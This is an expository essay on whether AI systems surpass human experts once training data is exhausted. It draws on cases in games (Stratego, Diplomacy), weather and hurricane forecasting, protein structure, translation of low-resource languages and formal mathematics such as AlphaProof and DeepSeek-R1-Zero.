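A much stronger program, Ataraxos, appeared in November 2025. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe how they built it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). They faced a problem that doesn't arise in Go, where the best move depends only on the position. In Stratego, the value of a bluff also depends on how often the player bluffs, because an opponent can exploit a player who bluffs too much. Two copies of a program playing each other can therefore keep changing strategy without either getting better. One bluffs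 more, the other learns to attack the bluffer, and the first stops bluffing.

Sokota and colleagues prevented this by pulling the program's choices towards random play and limiting how far each training step could change them. Early in training, they used a strong pull and large steps so the program improved quickly without settling on a predictable style. They gradually reduced both.

The researchers then trained a second network to predict the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play made this easy because the training program had access to every piece's identity. During a game, Ataraxos uses the second network to generate plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It plays out each candidate move from these arrangements, estimates how well the move tends to turn out, and raises the probability of choosing the better moves. This took an average of 1.26 seconds per move.

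Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars. The main part ran for one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, at about one five-hundredth of the computing cost.

The main test of Ataraxos was a series of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for over 600 weeks. They played over three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between games, and the researchers told him the program would not adapt to his play. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. It later beat visitors to the 2025 world championship 38–2. A version for Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

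By the Elo formula, Niemeijer's score corresponds to a deficit of about 300 points. Sokota and colleagues call this margin unprecedented at the highest level of human play. They cite Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, who says margins there are normally very small. Good Stratego requires risks and bluffs, which give a weaker player more chances than in chess, so this lead is more impressive than the same lead would be there. However, 20 games are a much weaker test for hidden weaknesses than the trained adversaries that beat KataGo.

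A program for Generals.io, an online strategy game, better fits the description "weakly superhuman". *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the program won 189 games and lost 67, a 74% win rate, against the player whom the community regards as the best of all time.

### Why two-player games suit self-play

Chess, Go, backgammon and Stratego are two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a program can learn to play well without any information about its opponents.

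The reason lies in the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing their own. Suppose V(a, b) is the first player's average result when the first player uses strategy a and the second uses b. If a\* and b\* are an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, then for all other strategies a and b,

V(a\*, b) ≥ V(a\*, b\*) ≥ V(a, b\*)

The left-hand inequality holds because any loss for the second player is a gain for the first. A second player who departs from b\* can't do better and may do worse, so the first player can use a\* against anybody. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Such a game can have several equilibria, but they all give the same result, so it doesn't matter which one a program finds.

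Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, prove that an idealised version of their self-play method reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof doesn't cover real programs, whose neural networks only approximate the ideal. KataGo's misjudgement of rings shows that an approximation can leave serious gaps.

With more players, or with interests that partly coincide, an equilibrium no longer offers this protection. In driving, for example, everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right, and either rule works well. But a driver who learned in simulated traffic where everyone kept left would be dangerous in a country where people keep right, and no amount of extra practice in that simulation would help.

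### Where human records still helped

A program can use human games to find good moves and to learn how people behave. Developers have found ways to do the first with self-play instead, but self-play is much less effective for the second.

In StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, the main difficulty was getting the program started. Players can choose from an enormous number of actions at any moment, so a program that acts at random will hardly ever find a sensible plan. DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore learned first from replays of human games and then improved through self-play. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, reports that AlphaStar won ten games and lost one against two professionals. Zoellner could fairly point out that it went beyond the human replays, but they still got it started.

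The board game Diplomacy presents both problems. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and they need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version, which has no negotiation, they can signal their intentions only through their moves. Everyone gives orders to all their units at the same time, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders. Bakhtin and colleagues describe one position in which exactly two sets of orders would save a player from trouble, and random choice would find either of them about once in a million tries.

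DipNet, an early program for no-press Diplomacy, learned from more than 150,000 human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) also trained a version of it further through self-play, and both versions beat the existing programs based on hand-written rules.

Bakhtin and colleagues built a program called DORA that learned to play Diplomacy without human games. It searched for good orders by taking sets that seemed promising and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, which worked much better than trying orders at random. DORA became superhuman in a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. Human examples are therefore not always necessary, even when a game has a huge number of possible actions.

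The full seven-player game turned out differently. One program trained on human games did very badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA also did poorly against six human-trained programs. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA had probably learned a different equilibrium from the one human players follow. Its moves suited games with other copies of DORA but not games with players that had human habits. The test included no human players, only programs that had learned those habits from human games.

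More self-play can't be relied on to solve this, because the rules of Diplomacy allow many conventions and don't determine which ones people use. Human games contain that information. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a program that combines self-play with human data. It looks for moves that earn high rewards but is penalized for straying too far from what a model of human play would do. A very large penalty would make it imitate people, while no penalty would leave it free to develop its own conventions. Programs with an intermediate penalty can play much better than pure imitators while predicting human moves at least as accurately.

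This problem arises when success depends on fitting in with other players' expectations, and having more than two players doesn't always cause it. Self-play has produced very strong programs for six-player poker, although there is no theoretical guarantee there either.

### Whether the data ran out

Zoellner's fifth point was that models are already superhuman where developers have used up the data. Board games show that a program can succeed despite a shortage of human records, but they don't show one becoming superhuman after its data ran out. AlphaGo Zero never used human games, so it couldn't exhaust them, and it didn't run short of its own. It produced 29 million games during the 40-day run and trained at any time on only the latest 500,000, because newer games came from stronger players.

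Self-play increases both the quantity and the quality of the data, because the program's games get better as the program improves. Adding more human games at the same level would not improve their quality. Self-play still doesn't guarantee that the games cover the full range of positions the program could face.

AlphaStar and AlphaGo Master come a little closer to what Zoellner described, because they began with human games and then went beyond them, but they did so by producing new games. CrazyAra may be the best candidate for a program that overcame a fixed supply of data, since it learned only from human games and still beat a champion. But it needed search, so part of its strength came from the rules. All three programs exceeded the limits of human records because they had another source of information.

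For board games, Zoellner's fifth point adds little to the third. A program that makes and scores its own examples can do without human records if its task takes little computation to simulate and success doesn't depend on human conventions. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that a backgammon program can generate as many games as it needs, but a program that learns to trade in a financial market might have only a fixed amount of historical data.

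## Sciences with a fixed stock of observations

A weather program has to learn from measurements. It can't produce more of them by playing against itself, and nobody can take new measurements of the weather in 1985. Protein scientists have a similar problem, because working out one structure in the laboratory can take months. If models beat the experts in such sciences, their success supports Zoellner's fifth point without relying on self-play.

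But scientific observations, such as Brahe's entries on Mars and temperature records, have an advantage over human games because they contain no human choices for a model to imitate. A model that learned to predict temperature records perfectly would be more accurate than every forecaster.

### Four decades of weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, an archive from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that describes the whole atmosphere hour by hour. ECMWF used a physics model to fill the gaps between readings from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites.

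Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, describe a typical stock of about 350,000 hourly snapshots of the weather from 1979 to 2022. Each snapshot records 71 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at about a million points. The model receives one snapshot and learns to predict the one six hours later. For a ten-day forecast, it makes 40 predictions in a row, using each as the input for the next.

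Developers have more or less used up this stock. They hold back a few years for testing and usually leave out the years before 1979, when satellites supplied much less data. Each new year adds only about 2.5% more data. Larger models can still gain more from the existing data, but only up to a point. Subramanian and colleagues found that results improved predictably with model size and computation until two bigger runs did worse than predicted. The largest model had 1.24 billion parameters and went through the archive about 14 times. Stronger regularization reduced the overfitting but didn't bring the loss down to the predicted level, so they think the model most likely needed more varied data.

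Even so, a model with 204 million parameters, trained in about six hours on 32 processors, made smaller errors than ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. This is close to what Zoellner described, because the model outperformed the physics forecast even though the data had run out and more would still have helped.

The comparison, however, is with another program, ECMWF's physics model, which calculates how air, heat and moisture move. Meteorologists have been improving it for decades. Nobody could match it by hand, so a model that beats it is better than an unaided person.

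ECMWF now runs its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically reduces errors by 5–15% in the medium range, which extends to about two weeks. Its rainfall forecasts are about 10% better, which makes them as accurate as the physics model's forecasts made half a day to a day later. In July 2025, ECMWF launched the ensemble version, which produces a range of possible forecasts, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

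The physics model is still more accurate in some comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) checked wind forecasts against measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations from July to November 2025. The physics ensemble was substantially better at every lead time, from one day to 15. Statistical corrections removed much of its advantage, and the rest was mostly in the first few days. The physics model may have done better partly because its grid squares are 9 km across, compared with about 31 km for AIFS. ECMWF's technical advisers nevertheless judged AIFS better for wind, especially over Europe and in flatter terrain.

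Average errors can also make an AI model look better than it is. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized both where it predicted the storm and where the storm occurred. A blurred forecast with no distinct storm may be penalized less. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, compared models from weather services around the world and found that by day ten all the AI forecasts had lost much of the wind variation at scales below about 2,000 km. The AI model with the lowest temperature errors after day seven achieved them by smoothing away features it couldn't predict.

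AI weather forecasts also depend on the physics model they compete with. According to ECMWF, the version of the AIFS ensemble introduced in May 2026 was trained on ERA5 and similar analyses, with no direct observations, and it starts each forecast from the physics system's estimate of current conditions. The previous version did worse when it started from the upgraded physics model's data, so ECMWF had to replace both models on the same day. Training on these analyses is a little like training a chess network on Stockfish's evaluations, except that observations keep correcting the analyses, so an AI model can learn where the physics model's forecasts tend to go wrong.

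### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is the hardest test for a model trained on a fixed archive, because the archive contains no example as extreme from the same place and time of year. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on records from 2018 and 2020. The 2020 set alone had over 160,000 heat records, counting each location and time separately.

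The AI models mostly beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast on ordinary weather, but the physics forecast was better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The AI models tended to predict less extreme conditions than occurred, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the larger their errors were. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that they behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

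In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average, 37°C, even if it has learned both possibilities exactly. The physics forecast is a single simulated outcome, so it might show 40°C. If researchers then look only at days that reached 40°C, the physics forecast will seem more informative than it was. Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this by also examining cases in which a forecast predicted a record, and the physics model still did better. But even in that check, one program was predicting an average and the other a single outcome.

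Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome. They scored them with the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and H(z) is 0 for values of z below the actual temperature and 1 from there upwards. A lower score is better. For a forecast of a single value, the score is simply the size of the error. They also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The table gives results for heat over land in 2022, with the improvements measured three days ahead:

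| Forecast | Improvement in CRPS over the physics ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (DeepMind) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (DeepMind) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics ensemble with statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |

The last column covers lead times from half a day to five days. It suggests that much of the physics ensemble's trouble with records came from errors that a simple correction can remove, though the AI models still scored better overall.

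These results cover one year and only temperature, and ECMWF has since increased the physics ensemble's resolution. They also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead of ECMWF's operational analysis, the AI models' lead on records became inconsistent. WeatherNext 2 was again ahead against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% at three days. The best AI ensembles therefore probably predict record heat better than the physics ensemble does. Zhang and colleagues' results still favour physics-based forecasts for record cold and wind, with the same doubt about comparing an average with a single outcome.

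### Hurricane forecasters

Hurricane forecasting provides a direct comparison with human experts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center look at many models before they publish an official forecast, and they usually do about as well as the best of them. DeepMind trained a competing model on global weather archives and records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of storms in 2025:

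| Region and lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, three days | 81.4 nautical miles | 66.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, five days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, three days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, five days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

DeepMind's error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller at three days but 3% larger at five. It predicted wind strength about as well as the forecasters did in the Atlantic and somewhat less well in the eastern Pacific.

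The model's lead has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, the model's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, while its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

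The forecasters had help from AI models, which they began using in their daily work in 2025, although some models weren't always available in time. They also deliberately give up a little accuracy by changing their forecast gradually, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around one that jumps back and forth every six hours. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

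DeepMind's model can fairly be called "weakly superhuman" at predicting a storm's track. It learned from a nearly fixed archive, with no equivalent of self-play.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of shapes that scientists have determined by experiment. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on nearly everything usable in the archive up to April 2018, when it held well over 100,000 structures.

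AlphaFold also uses amino-acid sequences, which are far more plentiful than solved structures because reading a sequence costs less. Given a protein, it looks up similar sequences from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

DeepMind got more from the archive by adding some of AlphaFold's own predictions to its training data. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) describes how DeepMind trained a first network on the solved structures and used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences. DeepMind then trained a new network from scratch on the solved structures and the predictions in which the first network had high confidence. According to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*, the mixture was 75% predictions and 25% solved structures.

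The second network was considerably more accurate, although no laboratory had supplied new structures. DeepMind gave it only part of a protein or a sample of the related sequences, so it had to reproduce the first network's prediction from less information. The case is similar to that of the distilled language models that outperformed their teachers. Unlike in self-play, nothing checked the new examples, so a confident mistake could go back into training.

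In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was 2.8. The other entrants were research groups with their own programs, so AlphaFold was well ahead of the best existing methods. But the contest couldn't show whether it was better than laboratory scientists, because entries were judged against their results.

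AlphaFold had used up the archive, but more structures of the same kind might not have helped much with ordinary proteins. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later built an open copy of AlphaFold and found that it still generalised well after they drastically reduced its training set.

AlphaFold 2 is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, because it has fewer clues about which parts of the protein touch. It usually predicts one shape, although many proteins switch between several and some have no stable shape. It is also poor at predicting how a small mutation will change a structure. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with laboratory measurements. Many matched very closely, but even some high-confidence predictions had parts of the protein in the wrong position.

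### Radiologists with AI support

Medical screening has produced some of the best evidence that AI can help experts, but it doesn't fit Zoellner's claim. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, either to radiologists with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

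The AI program estimated each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still decided whether to call her back. The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with radiologists who weren't. The program might find fewer cancers on its own than either group, and the trial would have had the same result if the program had helped mainly by directing radiologists' attention to the right place. To test whether the program is superhuman, researchers would have to have it make the decisions alone and compare it with the best radiologists.

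AI developers haven't run out of mammograms either. Hospitals take millions more every year, and privacy rules and the cost of collecting the images keep developers from using most of those that already exist.

### Predicting the next word

Language models are clearly superhuman at predicting the next token, the task they first train on. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two experiments with passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The first measured how often people guessed the next token correctly. The second estimated people's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is choosing between. Since nobody can give a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, people judged how likely one candidate was compared with another.

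On both measures, people did worse than GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters. The models had an advantage because they had trained on billions of tokens, while hardly anybody practises guessing tokens, and because OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's training data. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still plan poorly.

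Doing well at this task doesn't make a model a better writer, just as predicting people's moves well doesn't make Maia-3 as strong as the best players. The model has to predict clumsy words in a clumsy essay, and in a good mystery it only has to recognise the author's clues, not invent them.

Data hadn't run out in this experiment either. GPT-2 had trained on only a tiny fraction of the text on the web, and it was already better than people at predicting web text.

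### Languages with little text

The best places to look for counterexamples are domains with so few observations that a program can easily use them all. One example is Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost none of it is online, so researchers gave language models a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones.

ChrF scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that an early system had a ChrF score of 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model that could read the entire book at once, scored 59.1, above the human score of about 57.

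That human was a researcher who had briefly studied the same materials, not a Kalamang speaker. The model therefore beat a beginner who had the same data, which is impressive, but there is no reason to think that it could match a fluent speaker. Matching letter sequences is also a crude measure of quality. In a similar test in the same paper, native speakers of Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, judged the translations and found that the models were better at conveying meaning than at producing natural sentences.

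*Back to School* (2024) found that adding grammar books and dictionaries improved translation across 16 languages, especially those with little text on the web. But *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the Kalamang book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at learning from the explanations. The models tested had used all the available material but could have learned much more from it, and they still translated much worse than people who know the language.

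Ancient scripts are even harder because nobody can ask a speaker for more sentences. In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay tested a program on Linear B, a script from ancient Greece that Michael Ventris had deciphered in 1952. They gave the program a list of Greek words, and it correctly matched 67.3% of the Linear B words that had a Greek relative. The program did worse than Ventris even though its task was easier, since he had started without knowing that the language was Greek.

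Linear A, an older script from Crete, survives in only about 1,400 mostly short inscriptions, and nobody knows of a related language. By 2025 neither scholars nor programs had produced a reading that experts accepted. The data ran out in this domain and no superhuman model appeared, although models did no worse than people.

### Why failures rarely count as exhausted data

People are more likely to hear about AlphaFold than about a program that failed to read Linear A. Suppose developers have used up the data in 100 domains, and models beat the best experts in 20 of them. If 16 of the 20 successes become well known but only four of the 80 failures do, 80% of the well-known cases will be successes, although the true success rate is 20%.

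The word "exhausted" makes this worse. People may say that a model exhausted the data if it succeeds after training on all of it, but if it fails, they usually say there wasn't enough data. If only the successes count as exhausted, Zoellner's statement is true by definition and doesn't help predict what will happen when the next domain runs out of data.

A fairer test would choose domains by how much of their data developers had used, before checking how well the models performed. Weather comes closer to this than most examples, because Zoellner couldn't have picked it for its success. Pangu-Weather, one of the first AI models to rival ECMWF's physics forecasts, appeared in November 2022, three months after Zoellner's comment. But anyone who cites weather now is choosing it after seeing how well the models have done.

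Some failures are temporary, so a list of them can also mislead. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, learned from almost the same archive of protein structures as AlphaFold 2 but was far less accurate, so the main obstacle was the method. A better method might also learn more from a Kalamang grammar book. It is less likely to help with Linear A if the surviving inscriptions don't contain enough information to rule out the wrong readings.

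## Mathematics as a test of the claim

A program can produce more mathematics, though not more Linear A, and a computer can check whether the result is right. People have also left few examples of the hardest kinds of mathematical work, so mathematics is a good test of what models do when human records are scarce. Zoellner and Hobson discussed mathematics in 2022, and there is now enough evidence to judge most of their claims.

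Zoellner would have been "mildly surprised" if a large enough language model couldn't solve Project Euler (a website of mathematical programming puzzles), the MATH dataset of 12,500 school competition problems, and the Putnam (a yearly contest for North American undergraduates). The Putnam has 12 problems worth ten points each, and in many years the typical contestant scores no more than one or two points. Hobson counted about 240 Putnam problems over 20 years and thought a model couldn't learn much from so few. Hobson had no doubt that a model could get a perfect score if aliens supplied a billion similar problems with answers.

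Zoellner was right about the Putnam. In November 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90. The following month AxiomProver, a program from Axiom Math, proved all 12 problems of the 2025 contest in a form that a computer could check, though it finished some of the proofs after the six hours allowed to contestants.

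Besides its size, however, DeepSeek's model needed to learn from scores on its own attempts at 17,503 proof problems, which DeepSeek had collected from a competition mathematics website. That is about 70 times as many as Hobson's 240, but far fewer than a billion.

### The Yang–Mills question

Zoellner then asked whether an AI with a perfect Putnam score would also be superhuman at solving the Yang–Mills mass gap, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes in 2000. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists use approximations to it with great success, but 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that nobody had shown the exact quantum theory to be mathematically consistent.

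To win the prize, a solver must prove that the quantum theory exists in four dimensions and that it has a mass gap. A mass gap means that every state other than empty space has an energy of at least some fixed amount Δ > 0.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the first part. A committee led by the Nobel laureate David Gross checked the work and published a positive assessment on 10 November. According to Antipov's *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (2026), the second part was still open on 1 December and nobody had won the prize.

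Hobson had doubted that such an AI could read a description of the problem and write a publishable paper about it. Hobson thought the hard part would be learning how loosely worded human mathematics corresponds to formal statements, and that the AI would probably succeed if a physicist made the question precise and put the answers together.

The committee had much the same difficulty. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that it is harder to tell whether it proves what OpenAI said it did. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

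AI achieved a near-perfect Putnam score without also solving the mass gap problem. Newer models produced half of a solution about a year later. A Putnam problem has a fairly short solution that its author already knows, while the mass gap problem may not have a short solution.

### AlphaProof

Hobson also described how a program might get around the shortage of problems. It would practise formal proofs by something like self-play, learn from papers how human mathematics relates to formal mathematics, and then train a little on problems like the Putnam's. Google DeepMind built a program along these lines, AlphaProof, and entered it in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

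AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof starts with a goal, which is the statement to be proved. Each step, called a tactic, changes the goal into one or more simpler goals, and Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. To prove that the square of an even number n is even, for example, one tactic might replace n with 2k, so that the goal becomes showing that (2k)² is even. Another tactic can then prove this with algebra. When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and the original statement is guaranteed to follow from the definitions. Lean therefore determines whether a proof is correct, just as the rules of Go determine who has won a game.

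DeepMind trained AlphaProof in four stages:

1. A network with about 3 billion parameters learned to predict roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. The network then imitated about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs that volunteers have written.
3. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
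4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and trained on the attempts that succeeded.

The third stage turned a small set of problems into a very large one. Many of the translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a definite mathematical statement and can be a good exercise. If the error made the statement false, AlphaProof could learn from disproving it. Hobson's aliens would have had to supply answers with their problems, but these statements did not need to come with proofs because Lean could check whatever AlphaProof found.

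In the fourth stage, AlphaProof used a tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would need. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so shorter proofs scored higher. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. The search therefore scored such a position by its hardest part.

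For the hardest problems, DeepMind added another round of training at the time of the attempt. A language model wrote many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on those before returning to the original. If AlphaProof cannot solve a problem even once, it has no successful attempts to learn from. It may still solve an easier variant, and what it learns from that can help it solve the next one.

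At the Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of more than 600 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also proved a little over half of a collection of Putnam problems written in Lean.

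This performance was not superhuman, but the system quickly surpassed what it could have learned from its human examples alone. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They worked in ordinary language and within the time limit.

Formal mathematics is closer than Go to the situation in Zoellner's fifth point. Mathlib contains a large share of the mathematics that people have written in Lean, so DeepMind had used up most of the human-written material, and much more of it would surely have helped. AlphaProof kept improving because it could write its own proofs and check them with Lean. Zoellner's third point, about self-play, therefore again explains the fifth.

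### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Most mathematics has not been written in Lean. Developers can still use reinforcement learning on problems in ordinary language if each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, that a simple program can compare with the model's. This check is easier to run than Lean's but less strict, because it also rewards a model that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

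DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known example. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It then gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and science, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage.

The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training compared them with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for solution i, its advantage is

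Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

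DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems over two papers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives these scores:

| Model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, one attempt | 15.6% |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 71.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, most common answer of 64 | 86.7% |

The solutions also became much longer during training. The model began to check its work and to go back and try another method when something looked wrong, although the training did not directly reward these behaviors.

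Despite the "Zero" in its name, R1-Zero started from V3-Base, which had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a huge number of human solutions in which people check their work and change their minds. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The reinforcement learning might therefore have taught R1-Zero new mathematics, or only how to use consistently what was already in V3-Base's training data.

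### Does the training add ability?

Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

averaged over the problems. With k = 1 it measures reliability. With a large k it is closer to measuring what a model can do at all.

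Take a test with two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 3% of the time. After training it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 97.6% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the model's ability as measured by single attempts, but with 100 attempts the untrained model does far better. This is because training made the model repeat its most frequent approach and stop using the one that occasionally solved the second problem.

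Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but as k grew the original models matched them and usually scored higher. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

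Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. Given a great many attempts at the 30 AIME problems, the original version of a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find good solutions more often, but that those solutions were already within the original model's range. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, did go beyond its earlier range.

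*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives their view some unexpected support. Rewarding a mathematical version of the Qwen model at random raised its score on 500 problems from the MATH dataset by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when right answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from drawing out abilities the model already had. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other developers.

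One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for most of these problems, but they could check only a few by hand. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. On this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of the original on the AIME up to 1,024 attempts. This result depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning.

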